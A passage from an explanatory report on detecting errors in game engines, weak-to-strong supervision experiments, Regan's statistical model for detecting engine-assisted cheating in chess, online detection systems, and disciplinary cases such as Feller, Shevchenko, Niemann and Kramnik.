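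Another check mirrors the board left to right, which doesn't change who should win if neither side can still castle. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr ran checks of this sort on Leela and found equivalent positions that it evaluated as favoring opposite sides. Small differences in evaluation are normal, since an engine can search one move further ahead once a forced move has been made, but a change in which side is favored is an error.

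An engine can pass these tests and still be wrong if it is wrong in the same way each time. Wang and colleagues mention that KataGo by default averages its move preferences over the symmetries of the board. If a program averages its evaluations in this way over all eight orientations of a Go board, they will be identical in each one, and symmetry checks will find nothing, however badly the program misjudges the danger to the loops.

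Comparing an engine's evaluations over successive moves might work better. If both sides play the moves the engine predicts, its evaluation should stay roughly level, so a sudden sharp drop means that an earlier evaluation was wrong. AlphaGo's evaluation dropped this way against Lee, but only after it had played several more moves following its mistake. To prevent the mistake, an overseer would have had to play out the predicted moves in advance and check whether the evaluation dropped.

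Even then, the overseer can't work out what to play from a contradiction, but can use it to identify positions that need more engine time or a check by a second engine. The managers of the simulated teams struggled to identify such positions.

### Weak supervisors of stronger players

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked whether a weak player could train a strong one. They worked at OpenAI with language models of different sizes and used chess puzzles as one of their tests. A small model learned from correct solutions and then labeled new puzzles with its own answers, many of them wrong. A larger model, the student, trained on these flawed labels. For comparison, the researchers also trained the larger model on correct solutions, which gave a ceiling for its performance. They measured success as

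Recovered gap = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor solves 40% of puzzles, the student 50% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered a quarter of the gap.

The student could recover more than 40% of the gap when the supervisor was only a little smaller, but almost none of it with the weakest supervisors. For a given supervisor, the recovered share also fell as the student got larger, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to supervise systems far stronger than themselves. Using a chain of models, each training a slightly larger one, improved the results.

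This experiment tested choosing moves rather than finding errors. A student can outperform its supervisor because it already knows some chess and does not reproduce every mistake in the labels. The supervisor never checked the student's answers, and the researchers could tell which answers were right only because the puzzles had known solutions.

Shoresh and Loewenstein's trained manager came closer to being a weak judge, but it stopped helping once one partner was much stronger than the other. It had also learned from the results of many finished games, which gave it far more reliable feedback than most people get when they supervise a machine.

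## Statistical detection of engine use

Strong players choose many of the same moves as an engine without any help, so an official who suspects cheating needs to compare the number of moves that match the engine's with the number expected from an honest player of the same strength in the same positions. Kenneth Regan's model estimates that expected number, and FIDE uses the model to assess suspected cheating. Regan also applied it to freestyle games.

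### Why a count of matches misleads

In *Statistics and Analytics in Chess*, Regan (2013) reported that players rated 2800 matched the engine's first choice 57.8% of the time, compared with 45.8% for players rated 2000. Under the Elo formula, the stronger players would score 99% against the weaker ones, yet their match rates differ by only 12 percentage points.

How often a player's moves match the engine's depends about as much on the positions as on the player. As in the freestyle games, players match the engine more often in forcing positions, such as when the only sensible move is to recapture a queen. In the opening, players repeat moves they have memorized, often after preparing them with an engine. But in a quiet position with five moves of almost equal value, even a world champion might pick the engine's top-ranked move only one time in five. *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth,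 2011) left out the first eight moves of every game, repeated positions, and positions in which one side was more than three pawns ahead.

A player's style also affects how often their moves match the engine's. Anatoly Karpov and Mikhail Tal shared first place at Montreal in 1979, where Tal had the highest match rate, 61.6%, and Karpov had the lowest, 49.9%. Regan's model predicted 56.8% for Tal and 51.0% for Karpov, so about half of the gap came from the kinds of position they reached. In 2012 the grandmaster Le Quang Liem matched the engine on 69.1% of his moves in a Moscow tournament where he scored only 3½ points out of 9. A rule that punished everyone above 65% would have punished him despite his poor score.

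### From the value of a move to its probability

Regan's model uses no information about chess except the engine's evaluations. For each legal move i, it calculates the loss d_i, which is how much worse the move is than the engine's first choice, in pawns. Regan and Haworth found that people make larger errors when one side is already ahead, so they shrink the losses in those positions. A loss of one pawn counts as ln 2, or 0.69, in a level position, but only ln(5/4), or 0.22, when the player is already three pawns behind.

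The model describes a player with two numbers. Sensitivity, s, is lower for players who notice small differences between moves, and consistency, c, is higher for players who rarely make big mistakes. The model combines them as (d_i/s)^c, where d_i measures how much worse move i is than the best move. The result is 0 for the best move and grows as moves get worse. *stopped watches and data analytics* (2017) explains that changing s has the most effect when d_i is small. *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess* (Regan, 2024) gives the example of the two winners at Montreal, where Karpov had the lower s and Tal the higher c.

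The simpler version of the model, called log-linear, makes the probability of each move a fraction of p_1, the probability of the best move:

p_i = p_1 · e^(−(d_i/s)^c)

The double-logarithm version makes it a power of p_1:

p_i = p_1^(k_i), where k_i = e^((d_i/s)^c)

In both versions, p_1 takes whatever value makes the probabilities of all the legal moves add up to 1.

Suppose a position has three legal moves that lose 0, 0.09 and 0.36 pawns after scaling, and the player has s = 0.09 and c = 0.5, close to the values that Regan and Haworth fitted for grandmasters rated 2500 to 2600. Then (d_i/s)^c is 0, 1 and 2. In the log-linear version, the moves have weights of 1, 0.37 and 0.14, which add up to 1.50, so the best move has a probability of 1/1.50, or 67%. In the double-logarithm version, the other two moves have probabilities of p_1^2.72 and p_1^7.39, and the three probabilities add up to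 1 when p_1 is about 0.65. The last row of the table uses the values fitted for players rated 1600, s = 0.168 and c = 0.436.

| Player and version | Best move | Costs 0.09 | Costs 0.36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster, log-linear | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Grandmaster, double-logarithm | 65% | 31% | 4% |
| Player rated 1600, double-logarithm | 58% | 31% | 11% |

The weaker player plays the best move almost as often as the grandmaster but plays the worst move nearly three times as often. Regan prefers the double-logarithm version because, when he fits the log-linear version to real games, it badly underestimates how often people play the second- and third-best moves.

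To connect s and c with ratings, Regan and Haworth fitted them to games between players with nearly the same rating. Their model predicted a match rate of 55.0% for players rated 2600, whose actual rate was 54.2%, and 44.0% for players rated 1600, whose actual rate was 42.9%. Overestimates like these favor the accused, because a higher baseline makes a player's match rate look less unusual. *Cheating Detection and Player Estimation* (Regan, 2024) describes a later version trained on in-person games from 2010 to 2019, with ratings from 1025 to 2825. It has a third parameter for how far a player is tempted by moves that look good until the engine searches deeper.

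### From probabilities to a z-score

Adding up p_1 over all the positions a player faced gives the expected number of matches, E. If each move were independent of the others, the variance would also be a simple sum:

E = Σ p_1, σ² = Σ p_1(1 − p_1), z = (actual matches − E) / σ

Suppose a player faces 200 relevant positions over nine games and has a 55% chance of matching the engine's move in each. The expected number of matches is 110, with a standard deviation of 7.0. A total of 131 matches would give a z-score of about 3, and 145 matches, or 72.5%, would give about 5.

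Chess moves are not independent, because a player who finds the engine's plan may match it several times in a row. Regan therefore increases σ by an amount he works out from millions of trials on "Frankenstein Players", artificial players drawn at random from the games in his training data. He checks that their z-scores follow a normal distribution at every rating level. A 10% increase in σ would reduce a z-score of 5 to about 4.5.

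He also calculates z-scores for other quantities. For one, he counts any of several equally good moves as a match, which matters in 8% to 10% of positions. For another, he compares the total size of the player's errors with the total that the model predicts, so a move almost as good as the engine's first choice also gets credit.

### What a high score can justify

In 2013 Regan proposed three uses for the z-score. Arbiters could watch a player with a score of 3 more closely during a tournament. The same score could support other evidence, such as a witness who saw the player with a phone. He wanted a score above 5 to prove cheating without other evidence, though he thought 4.75 or 4.5 might be enough. In an October 2024 lecture, he said FIDE had since accepted 2.5 as enough when there is evidence from the playing hall.

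Regan judges these thresholds by how often honest players would reach them. *The Week in Chess*, an online collection of tournament games, covers about 1,000 performances a week, each consisting of one player's games in one event.

| z-score | Chance for one honest performance | How often an honest player would reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 740 | More than once a week |
| 4 | 1 in 32,000 | Every 7 months |
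| 4.5 | 1 in 300,000 | Every 6 years |
| 4.75 | 1 in 1 million | Every 20 years |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | Every 60 to 70 years |

For a quick check during an event, Regan produces a simpler index that compares a player's engine matches and errors with what is normal for their rating. The index has an expected value of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, and he marks 65 as amber, 70 as orange and 75 as red. It ignores how difficult the positions were, so it would give misleading results for players like Tal and Karpov. Only the full model can be used to determine whether a red result came from unusually forcing games.

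### Why a rare score is not proof

A z-score of 3 does not mean that the odds are 740 to 1 that the player cheated. Regan makes this point in *Littlewood’s Law* (2013), where he writes that "the computed odds are not the odds of cheating". To get those odds, we also need the base rate, which is the share of players who were cheating before anybody ran the test. If b is the base rate, S is the share of cheats whom the test flags and a is the share of honest players whom it flags, then the probability that a flagged player cheated is

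bS / (bS + (1 − b)a)

Regan estimates that between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 5,000 players cheat at in-person chess. At the lower rate, 10 of every 100,000 players would be cheating. A threshold of 3 would flag about 135 of the honest players, and a threshold of 4 would flag about 3.

| Threshold | Honest players flagged | Share of flagged players who cheated, if the test catches all 10 cheats | If it catches 5 |
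|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 135 | 7% | 4% |
| 4 | 3 | 76% | 61% |
| 5 | 0.03 | Over 99% | 99% |

Even if the test catches every cheat, 13 out of every 14 players with a score of 3 or more are innocent. A score of 4 or more makes cheating more likely than not, but about a quarter of the players who reach it would still be innocent, or more if the test misses some cheats. In practice, a higher threshold also catches fewer cheats, so the share caught would fall with each row of the table.

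Regan estimates that between 1 in 200 and 1 in 50 adults cheat online, and that the rate is higher among children. If 2,000 of the 100,000 players are cheating online and the test catches half of them, a flag at a score of 3 is right 88% of the time, compared with 4% in person, where cheating is rarer.

The odds that a flagged player cheated depend on how many cheaters the test catches, although Regan argues that they do not. In his example, 30,000 online players include 600 cheaters and one honest player who reaches a z-score of 4 by chance, which gives odds of 600 to 1. He reasons that if the test catches only a tenth of the cheaters, the honest player also becomes ten times less likely to reach 4, so the odds stay the same. But he calibrates the z-score so that about 1 in 30,000 honest players reaches 4, regardless of how many cheaters do. If the test catches 60 cheaters, the odds are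 therefore about 60 to 1.

### Many players, many tests

The base-rate calculation already allows for the number of people tested, since testing ten times as many players would multiply both the cheats and the false alarms by ten. But the odds are misleading if somebody picks out the most suspicious player and quotes them as though nobody else had been playing. In a tournament with 100 honest players, there is a 46% chance that at least one will score 2.5 or more, although the odds against any particular player doing so are about 160 to 1. Regan advises doing "absolutely nothing" about a score like that if there is no other evidence.

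Regan estimates that notable events produce about 100,000 performances a year. The chance that some honest player will reach a score of 5 in a given year is then about 1 in 35. Regan thinks it is too strict to count the whole year's performances against every accusation, because real cheats turn up during the year too. He suggests counting 25,000 to 50,000 instead, which puts the chance of an error between 1 in 140 and 1 in 70. He interprets "comfortable satisfaction", the standard used in sports arbitration, as a final confidence of 99% to 99.9%. At 1 in 70, a score of 5 would fall just short of 99%.

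Testing one person repeatedly creates the same problem. If officials test all 25 events that a busy professional may play in a year, an honest player has about a 3% chance of scoring 3 or more at least once that year and a 29% chance over ten years. The problem also arises when investigators search within a single event. A nine-game tournament contains 45 different runs of consecutive games, so testing them all gives up to a 6% chance of finding a score of 3 or more in an honest player's results.

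Several moderately high z-scores in one tournament can show that somebody probably cheated without showing who. Regan imagines a field of 500 in which three players each have a z-score of 3.54, which an honest player would reach about once in 5,000 events. He combines these into a z-score of 6.13, with odds of billions to one, and concludes that some cheating almost certainly took place. Those odds apply only if the three players were chosen in advance. If they could be any three of the 500, the same result should happen by chance in about 1 in 6,500 honest tournaments of that size. This is still strong evidence, but 100,000 performances a year would fill 200 such tournaments, so we should expect a coincidence like this about once every 30 years.

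### Wrong ratings and missed cheats

All these calculations assume that the player's rating is accurate. Children often improve faster than their ratings rise, and during the pandemic many ratings stayed the same while players kept improving. A player whose true strength is 300 points above their rating would match the engine about 4.5 percentage points more often than the model predicts. Over 200 positions, that would be nine extra matches, adding about 1.3 to an honest player's z-score.

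Regan says outdated ratings cause many unwarranted suspicions. He corrects for this by estimating how much each young player has improved since their rating was last reliable, at about 15 points a month for teenagers and 25 for children under 12. In large open tournaments, he often adjusts the ratings of more than half the field. He can check the adjustment against the tournament as a whole. If the young players' scores are too high on average, the baseline is probably wrong, since they are unlikely to all be cheating. The same check should help if honest players have come to play more like engines since 2019, when his training data end.

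When a player's rating is wrong, collecting more games increases the resulting error in the z-score. The excess matches grow in proportion to the number of moves, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. An error of 100 rating points adds about 0.4 to the z-score over nine games but about 2.5 over 300 games. Regan has validated his formulas on samples of 4, 9 and 16 games, and he warns against applying them to the 300 or more that a regular online competitor can play in half a year.

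Critics have also objected that the method misses some cheats. Light assistance is hard to detect from moves alone. Regan accepts that an insignificant score ends the statistical case against a player. He is troubled instead by scores between 2 and 5, where most of his serious cases fall. Even heavy help can produce a modest score in a small sample. An accomplice confessed to helping the French grandmaster Sébastien Feller in four games. On 71 moves from those games, the match test gave only 2.18, although the error test gave 3.37.

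Nobody knows what share of cheaters the model catches. Regan can measure how often it flags honest players, because he has millions of moves from people who were almost all honest. Measuring how often it misses cheaters would require a large set of games in which someone had independently established which players had help, and few such games exist.

One reader of *Littlewood's Law* called the method a poor solution because false positives were guaranteed. Regan replied that his odds are the rate at which false positives will happen. He thinks players should agree on a threshold and accept the small risk as a condition of competing, and he notes that a sanction need not include a formal finding of cheating. This answers the objection about certainty, but only if the model is as well calibrated far out in the tail of the bell curve as it is near the middle. At a threshold of 5 standard deviations,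 which chance alone would exceed once in 3.5 million trials, small errors in the model can change the odds a great deal.

### Detection on a large playing site

Besides the moves, online sites can use the time a player took over each one, and they can compare accounts over thousands of games. Chess.com, one of the largest sites, describes its system in *Cheating And Fair Play On Chess.com*. The system checks more than 100 features of a player's games and closes an account automatically when a combination of them is extremely improbable. In early 2025 the site analyzed about 20 million games a day. It also shows players an accuracy score after each game but does not treat a high score as evidence of cheating.

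*Fair Play And Cheat-Detection*, an older Chess.com document, says that a team of specialists reviewed every case before the site closed an account. About 90% of closures are now automatic, according to *Titled Review Process Explained*. Because players with master titles can play very accurate games without help, a committee of eight analysts handles their cases. The account stays open unless every analyst assigned to the case agrees that the player cheated.

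By contrast, *Derived metrics for the game of Go* (2020) reported that fully automated detection had proved impossible in chess. In online Go at that time, the only evidence of cheating, apart from a few confessions, was the gut feeling of strong players. The share of closures that are automatic doesn't show how accurate those closures are.

Chess.com closed 148,623 accounts for fair-play violations in June 2026, including 18 belonging to titled players, according to *Bears, Bullet, Brilliant* (2026). The monthly average in early 2025 was about 105,000. The increase could be due to more players, more cheating or better detection. TarjeiJS, in *100,000 Accounts Closed Per Month As Chess.com Eyes New Anti-Cheating Measures*, put the closures at about 0.3% of the people who use the site in a month. That is a little below Regan's range for online cheating, but closures exclude cheats the site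 missed and include players who broke other rules, for example by losing on purpose to lower their rating.

The site acknowledges that it accepts some wrongful closures, because a threshold high enough to prevent them all would let tens of thousands of cheats continue. It doesn't publish an error rate, so the closest evidence is its record of appeals. From January to March 2025 it closed about 314,000 accounts, reviewed about 28,000 appeals and granted 0.2% of them, or about 56. If every innocent player had appealed and won, about 1 closure in 5,600 would have been wrong. But an innocent player may not bother to appeal, or may be unable to prove their innocence to the company that closed the account. Regan considers an error rate of 1 in 200 about right for a final decision. At that rate, about 740 of the closures in June 2026 would have been mistakes.

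Outsiders can't settle the question, because Chess.com keeps its methods secret so that cheaters can't study them. Harvard statistician Natesh Pillai reviewed the algorithms in 2016 and confirmed that they worked as the company intended, and the US Chess Federation endorsed the system in 2020 after its own experts examined it. Both reviews predate the current volume of account closures. The site has also shown its system to leading grandmasters under nondisclosure agreements, and several of them praised it.

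The site relies less on statistics in prize events. It has required every participant to run monitoring software since September 2025, and *Fair Play Update* (2025) reports significantly fewer cases of cheating in these events since then. Closer monitoring should catch a larger share of cheats, so the drop in cases suggests that fewer people tried to cheat.

### Using the order of the moves

Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, criticize Regan's z-score on two grounds. It adds up a player's matches with the engine's moves across all positions, so it doesn't reflect when the good moves came. It also assumes a fixed number of games, so an official who recalculates it after every round and stops at the first high score will accuse too many honest players.

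Their alternative tracks how the difficulty of the positions and the quality of the moves change together during a game. If x_t is the difficulty at move t and q_t is the quality of the move played, they calculate what mathematicians call a Lévy area:

A = ½ Σ (x_(t−1) · q_t − x_t · q_(t−1))

Suppose the difficulty over three moves is 0, 1, 0. If the only high-quality move comes last, the qualities are 0, 0, 1 and A is +½. If it comes first, they are 1, 0, 0 and A is −½. Average difficulty and quality are the same in both cases, and only the order differs. In Turk and Polson's model, an honest player makes worse moves in harder positions, which gives an area of about zero on average. A player with engine help makes good moves just after hard positions, which gives a positive area. The full test combines six such areas, which also involve the stage of the game and the running count of engine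 matches.

To allow for continuous monitoring, the test turns each game into a multiplier. It first works out p, the chance that an honest player would produce a game at least as unusual, and then calculates

f(p) = (1 − p + p ln p) / (p (ln p)²)

An ordinary game with p = 0.5 has a multiplier of 0.64, and a surprising one with p = 0.01 has a multiplier of about 4.5. The test multiplies these together as the games arrive and flags the player if the product reaches 100. Three games in a row at p = 0.01 would bring the product to 88, and a fourth would take it well past 100. For an honest player the multiplier averages no more than 1, so by Ville's inequality the product has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however often officials check it.

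Turk and Polson tested the method only on simulated games. It flagged none of 400 honest players over matches of up to 60 games. It caught 46% of players with moderate help and 98% of those with the strongest help, half of them within about 14 games. When single games were compared, even one played with the strongest help looked more suspicious than an honest one only 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

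Turk and Polson also reshuffled the quality of the moves within simulated honest games, leaving every total unchanged. Regan's z-score could not distinguish the reshuffled games from the originals, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. The new test caught 61% of the reshuffled players within 40 games. In another simulation, where help raised the quality of every move a little, the totals separated assisted from honest games perfectly, while the order of the moves did so only slightly better than guessing. They therefore recommend using both totals and order.

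Turk and Polson's simulations of cheating assume that move quality rises one move after difficulty does, and the test's success depends on this delay. But a person who consults an engine in a hard position would normally play its suggestion in that same position. If quality rises and falls with difficulty on the same move, each pair of terms in the formula cancels and the area is exactly zero. Turk and Polson give no evidence from real games that the delay occurs, so the simulations do not show that real engine help leaves the pattern the test looks for.

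Turk and Polson also tested simulated players modeled on three real ones, but did not analyze any of the real players' games. The test flagged 1 of 300 simulated matches by a player like Magnus Carlsen, none of 300 by one like the American grandmaster Awonder Liang, and none of 400 by one like Hikaru Nakamura. Turk and Polson set the simulated players' average accuracy to match published figures or a typical level for the player's rating, and included no link between difficulty and later quality. The results show that high accuracy alone does not set off the test, but they are not evidence of whether any real player used an engine.

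The 1% guarantee applies to each player separately, so monitoring 100,000 honest players could produce as many as 1,000 false flags. Turk and Polson nevertheless write at one point that officials could monitor any number of players without a correction. To expect no more than one false flag, officials would have to raise the limit from 100 to 100,000. By Turk and Polson's formula for detection time, catching the strongest help would then take about 37 games instead of 15.

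The guarantee also holds only if the honest games used for comparison reflect how the player performs now. A player who has improved or changed openings may look unusual for innocent reasons, and Regan faces the same difficulty with outdated ratings. Turk and Polson warn that the absence of a flag does not prove a player innocent. They propose a trial next on public games, with known cases of engine help mixed in.

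## Cases of proven and alleged engine use

A high z-score can start an investigation but has rarely been enough to settle one. In the best-known cases, officials reached a finding because somebody discovered a phone, read a message or confessed.

### From complaint to appeal

FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024), in force since November 18, 2024, cover all FIDE-rated games played in person and official FIDE events online. Anyone registered with FIDE can complain in writing to its Fair Play Commission. During a tournament, the complaint goes to the chief fair-play officer or chief arbiter, who investigates on the spot. A complaint based only on someone playing too well for their rating counts as manifestly unfounded.

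The commission can appoint a panel of up to three members, who consider physical evidence, what witnesses saw and a statistical report, and can ask grandmasters for an opinion. The panel can dismiss the complaint only if its members are unanimous. Otherwise it must inform the accused player in writing, allow a response and report to the full commission, which votes on whether to send the case to FIDE's Ethics and Disciplinary Commission for judgment. A player found guilty can take the case to an appeal chamber within 21 days. The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) in Lausanne, Switzerland, hears appeals against the chamber's decisions.

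The Fair Play Commission has to prove its case to the judges' "comfortable satisfaction", which FIDE (2021) defined in its rules for supervised online events as more than a balance of probability but less than proof beyond a reasonable doubt. A z-score above 5.00 in person, or 4.25 online, creates a presumption of cheating that the player must rebut. About one honest performance in 100,000 reaches 4.25. The regulations put the odds of guilt at that score at about 1,000 to 1, which would be right if 1% of online players cheated and the test caught all of them. A score of 2.50 can support other evidence.

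An honest player would probably struggle to rebut the presumption. Nobody can prove that they had no phone, although a player might show that their rating was out of date or that they had prepared the moves at home. The 2021 online rules make rebuttal slightly easier because they require proof only on the balance of probability.

FIDE can also punish accusers. Its rules used to say in general terms that a false accusation abuses freedom of expression. FIDE (2024) replaced this with a definition: a public or private allegation made without acceptable grounds for reasonable suspicion. Players may still report a suspicion privately to an arbiter during an event. An unfounded complaint can bring a warning, and severe or repeated cases can go to the ethics commission. An accusation is severe if it damages or distracts the accused player, which normally means the accuser has spread it to other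 players or posted it on social media.

### A message, a photograph and a locked toilet

Sébastien Feller played for France at the 2010 Chess Olympiad in Khanty-Mansiysk, Russia. Cyril Marzolo, an international master who had stayed in France, followed the games online, ran an engine and texted moves to the team captain, Arnaud Hauchard. Hauchard signalled them to Feller by standing behind particular tables in the playing hall. The scheme was exposed after a French federation official saw a message on Marzolo's phone. Marzolo confessed to helping in four games, while Feller denied cheating. FIDE banned Feller for two years and nine months from August 2012, Hauchard for three years and Marzolo for 18 months. The result of Regan's match test for those games was below even FIDE's lower threshold.

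Igors Rausis, a grandmaster from Latvia who later represented the Czech Republic, reached a rating of almost 2700 in his late fifties. FIDE's fair-play officials were already watching him when someone photographed him with a phone in a toilet cubicle at a tournament in Strasbourg in July 2019. He admitted the phone was his. FIDE's ethics commission banned him for six years and took away his grandmaster title, a penalty it later reviewed in *Case no. 6/2024*.

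On October 13, 2024, at the Spanish Team Championship in Melilla, someone found a phone in a toilet with a handwritten note asking people not to touch it. The chief arbiter had the room locked to see who would come back. Kirill Shevchenko, a 22-year-old grandmaster ranked in the world's top 100, tried the locked door but did not use another toilet that was open. His first two opponents had also complained about how often he left the board. The organizers expelled him, and within days he admitted hiding the phone and using it during a game to open Lichess, which offers engine analysis. He denied using an engine and said the phone had not affected his play.

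Regan tested the games with several engines. One produced a z-score above 2.5, but the newer ones did not, and the chamber decided that the figures neither established engine use nor cleared him. We would expect an unclear result from so few moves. Suppose a game has 30 relevant positions and the player has a 55% chance of matching the engine in each. The expected number of matches is 16.5, with a standard deviation of 2.7. The player would need 24 matches to reach a z-score of 2.5, and even 30 out of 30 would give slightly less than 5. So a single game like this could never create FIDE's presumption of cheating, however the player chose the moves.

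In March 2025 the chamber found Shevchenko guilty because he had attempted to cheat, which FIDE's rules treat as cheating. It banned him for three years, with one year suspended, but let him keep his title because he had confessed, cooperated and shown remorse, and had been under stress from death threats. Both sides appealed. In FIDE's *Case no: 06/2024* (2025), the Fair Play Commission argued that using the phone was already cheating and that removing the title would deter others. Shevchenko's lawyer asked for a ban of no more than 12 months and pointed out that other players had received shorter bans without confessing.

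The appeal chamber unanimously sided with the commission. TarjeiJS reports in *FIDE Strips Shevchenko Of GM Title, Upholds 3-Year Ban In Cheating Case* that Shevchenko was the fourth player to lose the grandmaster title. The active part of his ban ended on October 18, 2026. FIDE's rules did not require proof that an engine had chosen any of his moves, and nobody had established that one had.

In March 2025 the Chinese Weiqi Association, which governs Go in China, banned the 19-year-old professional Qin Siyue for eight years and revoked her professional rank. It found that she had hidden a phone and used an AI program on it during a game at the national championships in December 2024.

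### Ivanov and the refused searches

In December 2012, Borislav Ivanov, a Bulgarian player rated 2227, scored six points from nine games in a strong open tournament in Zadar, Croatia, a result expected of someone rated almost 2700. Organizers searched him and found nothing. Regan analyzed the moves and reported that an honest player with Ivanov's rating would almost never agree with an engine so closely. Ivanov denied cheating.

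The statistics made other players suspicious, but he was still entering tournaments ten months later. That October, at an event in Blagoevgrad, he refused to take off his shoes for an inspection and forfeited. After he refused another search in Spain in December, the Bulgarian federation banned him permanently. Nobody ever found a device, so his alleged method remains unproved.

Refusing a search is weaker evidence of cheating than being found with a phone, because an honest player may object to undressing in front of officials. But if players could refuse without consequences, searches would catch only careless cheaters. FIDE now lists refusing a search or scan as a violation in its own right, and in a 2023 case it banned an amateur for a year after he refused a scan.

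### Niemann, Miura and Metta

Hans Niemann, a 19-year-old American grandmaster, beat Magnus Carlsen at the Sinquefield Cup in St. Louis on September 4, 2022. Carlsen withdrew the next day and later wrote that he believed Niemann had cheated more, and more recently, than he had admitted. Niemann had admitted cheating online when he was 12 and 16, but denied ever cheating in person. That October, Chess.com reported that he had probably cheated in more than 100 online games, but it found no clear proof that he had cheated in person. Neither Regan nor FIDE's investigators found any sign of cheating in his in-person games.

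Niemann sued Carlsen, Chess.com and others for at least $100 million. A federal judge dismissed the suit in June 2023, and the parties settled in August, after which Chess.com let Niemann play on the site again. In December, FIDE's ethics commission fined Carlsen €10,000 for withdrawing without a valid reason but cleared him of making a reckless accusation. Under FIDE's rules, the test is whether the accuser had grounds for reasonable suspicion. Niemann's admitted online cheating gave Carlsen some grounds, although no official body has found that Niemann cheated in person.

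Officials cleared the shogi professional Hiroyuki Miura of using an engine. In October 2016, three days before he was due to challenge for the Ryuo title, one of the most valuable in shogi, the Japan Shogi Association suspended him until the end of the year and gave his place to another player. Other professionals had complained that he often left the room during games and that his moves resembled an engine's.

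An independent panel led by a former prosecutor-general reported in late December that there was no evidence of cheating. It had Miura's devices examined and found no trace of engine use during games. Accusers had reported that he was away from the board for about half an hour in one game, but video showed no such absence. The panel also rejected the move-matching figures, since the match rate changed each time someone ran the analysis and other professionals had similar rates. It nevertheless called the suspension unavoidable, given what the association knew at the time. The association apologized, its president resigned, and it reached a settlement with Miura in May 2017, long after the title match had ended.

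Carlo Metta, an Italian amateur, played Go for his country in an online European team league. In 2018 the league's officials punished him because 98% of his moves between move 50 and move 150 of one game were among the top three choices of the Go program Leela. An appeals committee overturned the decision. The 98% figure means little without a baseline from honest players, especially because the officials counted any of three moves as a match and checked only part of the game.

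### What settled the cases

| Player | Main evidence | Time from event to outcome | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feller (chess) | Text messages, accomplice's confession | 22 months | Banned for 2 years 9 months |
| Rausis (chess) | Photograph, admission | 5 months | Banned for 6 years, lost title |
| Shevchenko (chess) | Hidden phone, admission | 10 months | Banned for 3 years (1 suspended), lost title |
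| Qin (Go) | Hidden phone | 3 months | Banned for 8 years, lost rank |
| Ivanov (chess) | Statistics, then refused searches | 12 months | Permanent national ban, no device found |
| Niemann (chess) | Suspicion after one game, admitted online cheating | 15 months | No finding of in-person cheating |
| Miura (shogi) | Colleagues' suspicions, move matching | 11 weeks from suspension | Cleared |
| Metta (Go) | Move matching | Under a year | Cleared on appeal |

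None of these bans rested on statistics alone. When move matching was the main evidence, as with Miura and Metta, an independent review did not uphold the finding. Both cases relied on crude match counts rather than a model like Regan's, so they show that simple matching is poor evidence but give little indication of how well a calibrated z-score of 5 would withstand review.

Most of Chess.com's account closures are automatic and based on evidence from the games. Losing an account matters less than losing a career, so an online site can tolerate a higher rate of mistakes than a federation can.

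Acting quickly can also be a mistake. The shogi association suspended Miura within days of hearing the complaints, then took 11 weeks to clear him. It could have let him play under close supervision instead. Searching his belongings and barring him from leaving the building would have protected the match and harmed him much less.

### Kramnik's public accusations

Vladimir Kramnik, the world champion who lost to Deep Fritz in 2006, began posting about suspected cheats in Chess.com's weekly blitz event in September 2023. According to FIDE's *Case no. 12/2025* (2026), he listed players' names next to statistics about their results, called the event "Cheating Tuesdays" and invited readers to draw their own conclusions. He singled out players including the grandmasters Hikaru Nakamura, David Navara and Daniel Naroditsky, who had played the 2014 match with Rybka against Stockfish. The Fair Play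 Commission complained that he had also targeted children as young as ten.

Kramnik relied mainly on winning streaks, accuracy scores and performance ratings. The commission asked Regan, David Smerdon (a grandmaster and economist) and Jeff Sonas (a statistician) to review his claims. They agreed that Nakamura's streaks were consistent with normal play, and Smerdon found the same for the top 50 blitz players on the site. Regan found no evidence of cheating in Nakamura's or Naroditsky's games in the weekly event.

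Long winning streaks are less surprising than they look because these players play so many games. A player who wins 90% of games against much weaker opponents has under a 1% chance of winning the next 45 in a row, but over 10,000 games should have about nine separate streaks of at least that length.

Navara told FIDE that the accusations caused panic attacks and sleep problems, and that he had suicidal thoughts in June 2024. His rating quickly fell by 68 points. Friends of Naroditsky described him as consumed by anxiety and obsessed with proving his innocence. ChessBase's *Kramnik files lawsuit against FIDE* reports that Naroditsky spoke in his final stream about the strain. He died in October 2025, aged 29. The Fair Play Commission mentioned his death in its complaint but did not claim that the accusations had caused it.

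FIDE's management filed its own complaint three weeks after Naroditsky's death, more than two years after the first posts. Kramnik denied accusing anyone. He said he had published accurate statistics that warranted further investigation, and that he was not responsible for how readers interpreted them. He also said he had offered to work with FIDE and submit his methods for independent review, but FIDE had ignored him.

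The three judges disagreed about how much Kramnik's intentions mattered. The majority asked how a reasonable observer would understand the posts, and concluded that repeatedly linking named players to suspicions of cheating was an attack on their dignity. The chairman, Khaled Arfa, dissented on several charges because he thought Kramnik only wanted to inform people and prompt investigations. All three still found Kramnik guilty of cyberbullying. They noted that nobody responsible for the main detection systems, including Regan's, uses them to publish data about named individuals.

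On July 3, 2026, FIDE announced that Kramnik would receive a two-year ban, with the second year suspended, and 12 months of unpaid service to the chess community. The Fair Play Commission had asked for four years and a €25,000 fine. The judges also found that he had failed to cooperate with the investigation, but dismissed charges that he had breached general duties of integrity and accountability or harmed FIDE's reputation. They did not rule on whether his method could detect cheats, because he had not fully disclosed it.

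*Крамник обжаловал дисквалификацию ФИДЕ* (Алешин, 2026) reports that Kramnik appealed the same month, alleging repeated procedural violations. CAS scheduled a hearing for December 4, 2026, and Kramnik is separately suing FIDE in Lausanne for about $675,000, according to РИА Новости's *Стала известна дата слушаний в CAS по апелляции Крамника на решение FIDE* (2026). No CAS ruling was public by December 5, so the sanction could still change. Kramnik has also sued Navara, Chess.com and the news site Chessdom for defamation in Geneva.

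The case shows a weakness in FIDE's process as well as in Kramnik's conduct. FIDE's rules require players to report suspicions in confidence, but a player who never hears what happened to a report may decide to go public. The commission can also act against unfounded accusations on its own initiative, and acting in 2023 or 2024 would have caused much less harm than waiting until late 2025.

### Scanners, delays and supervision

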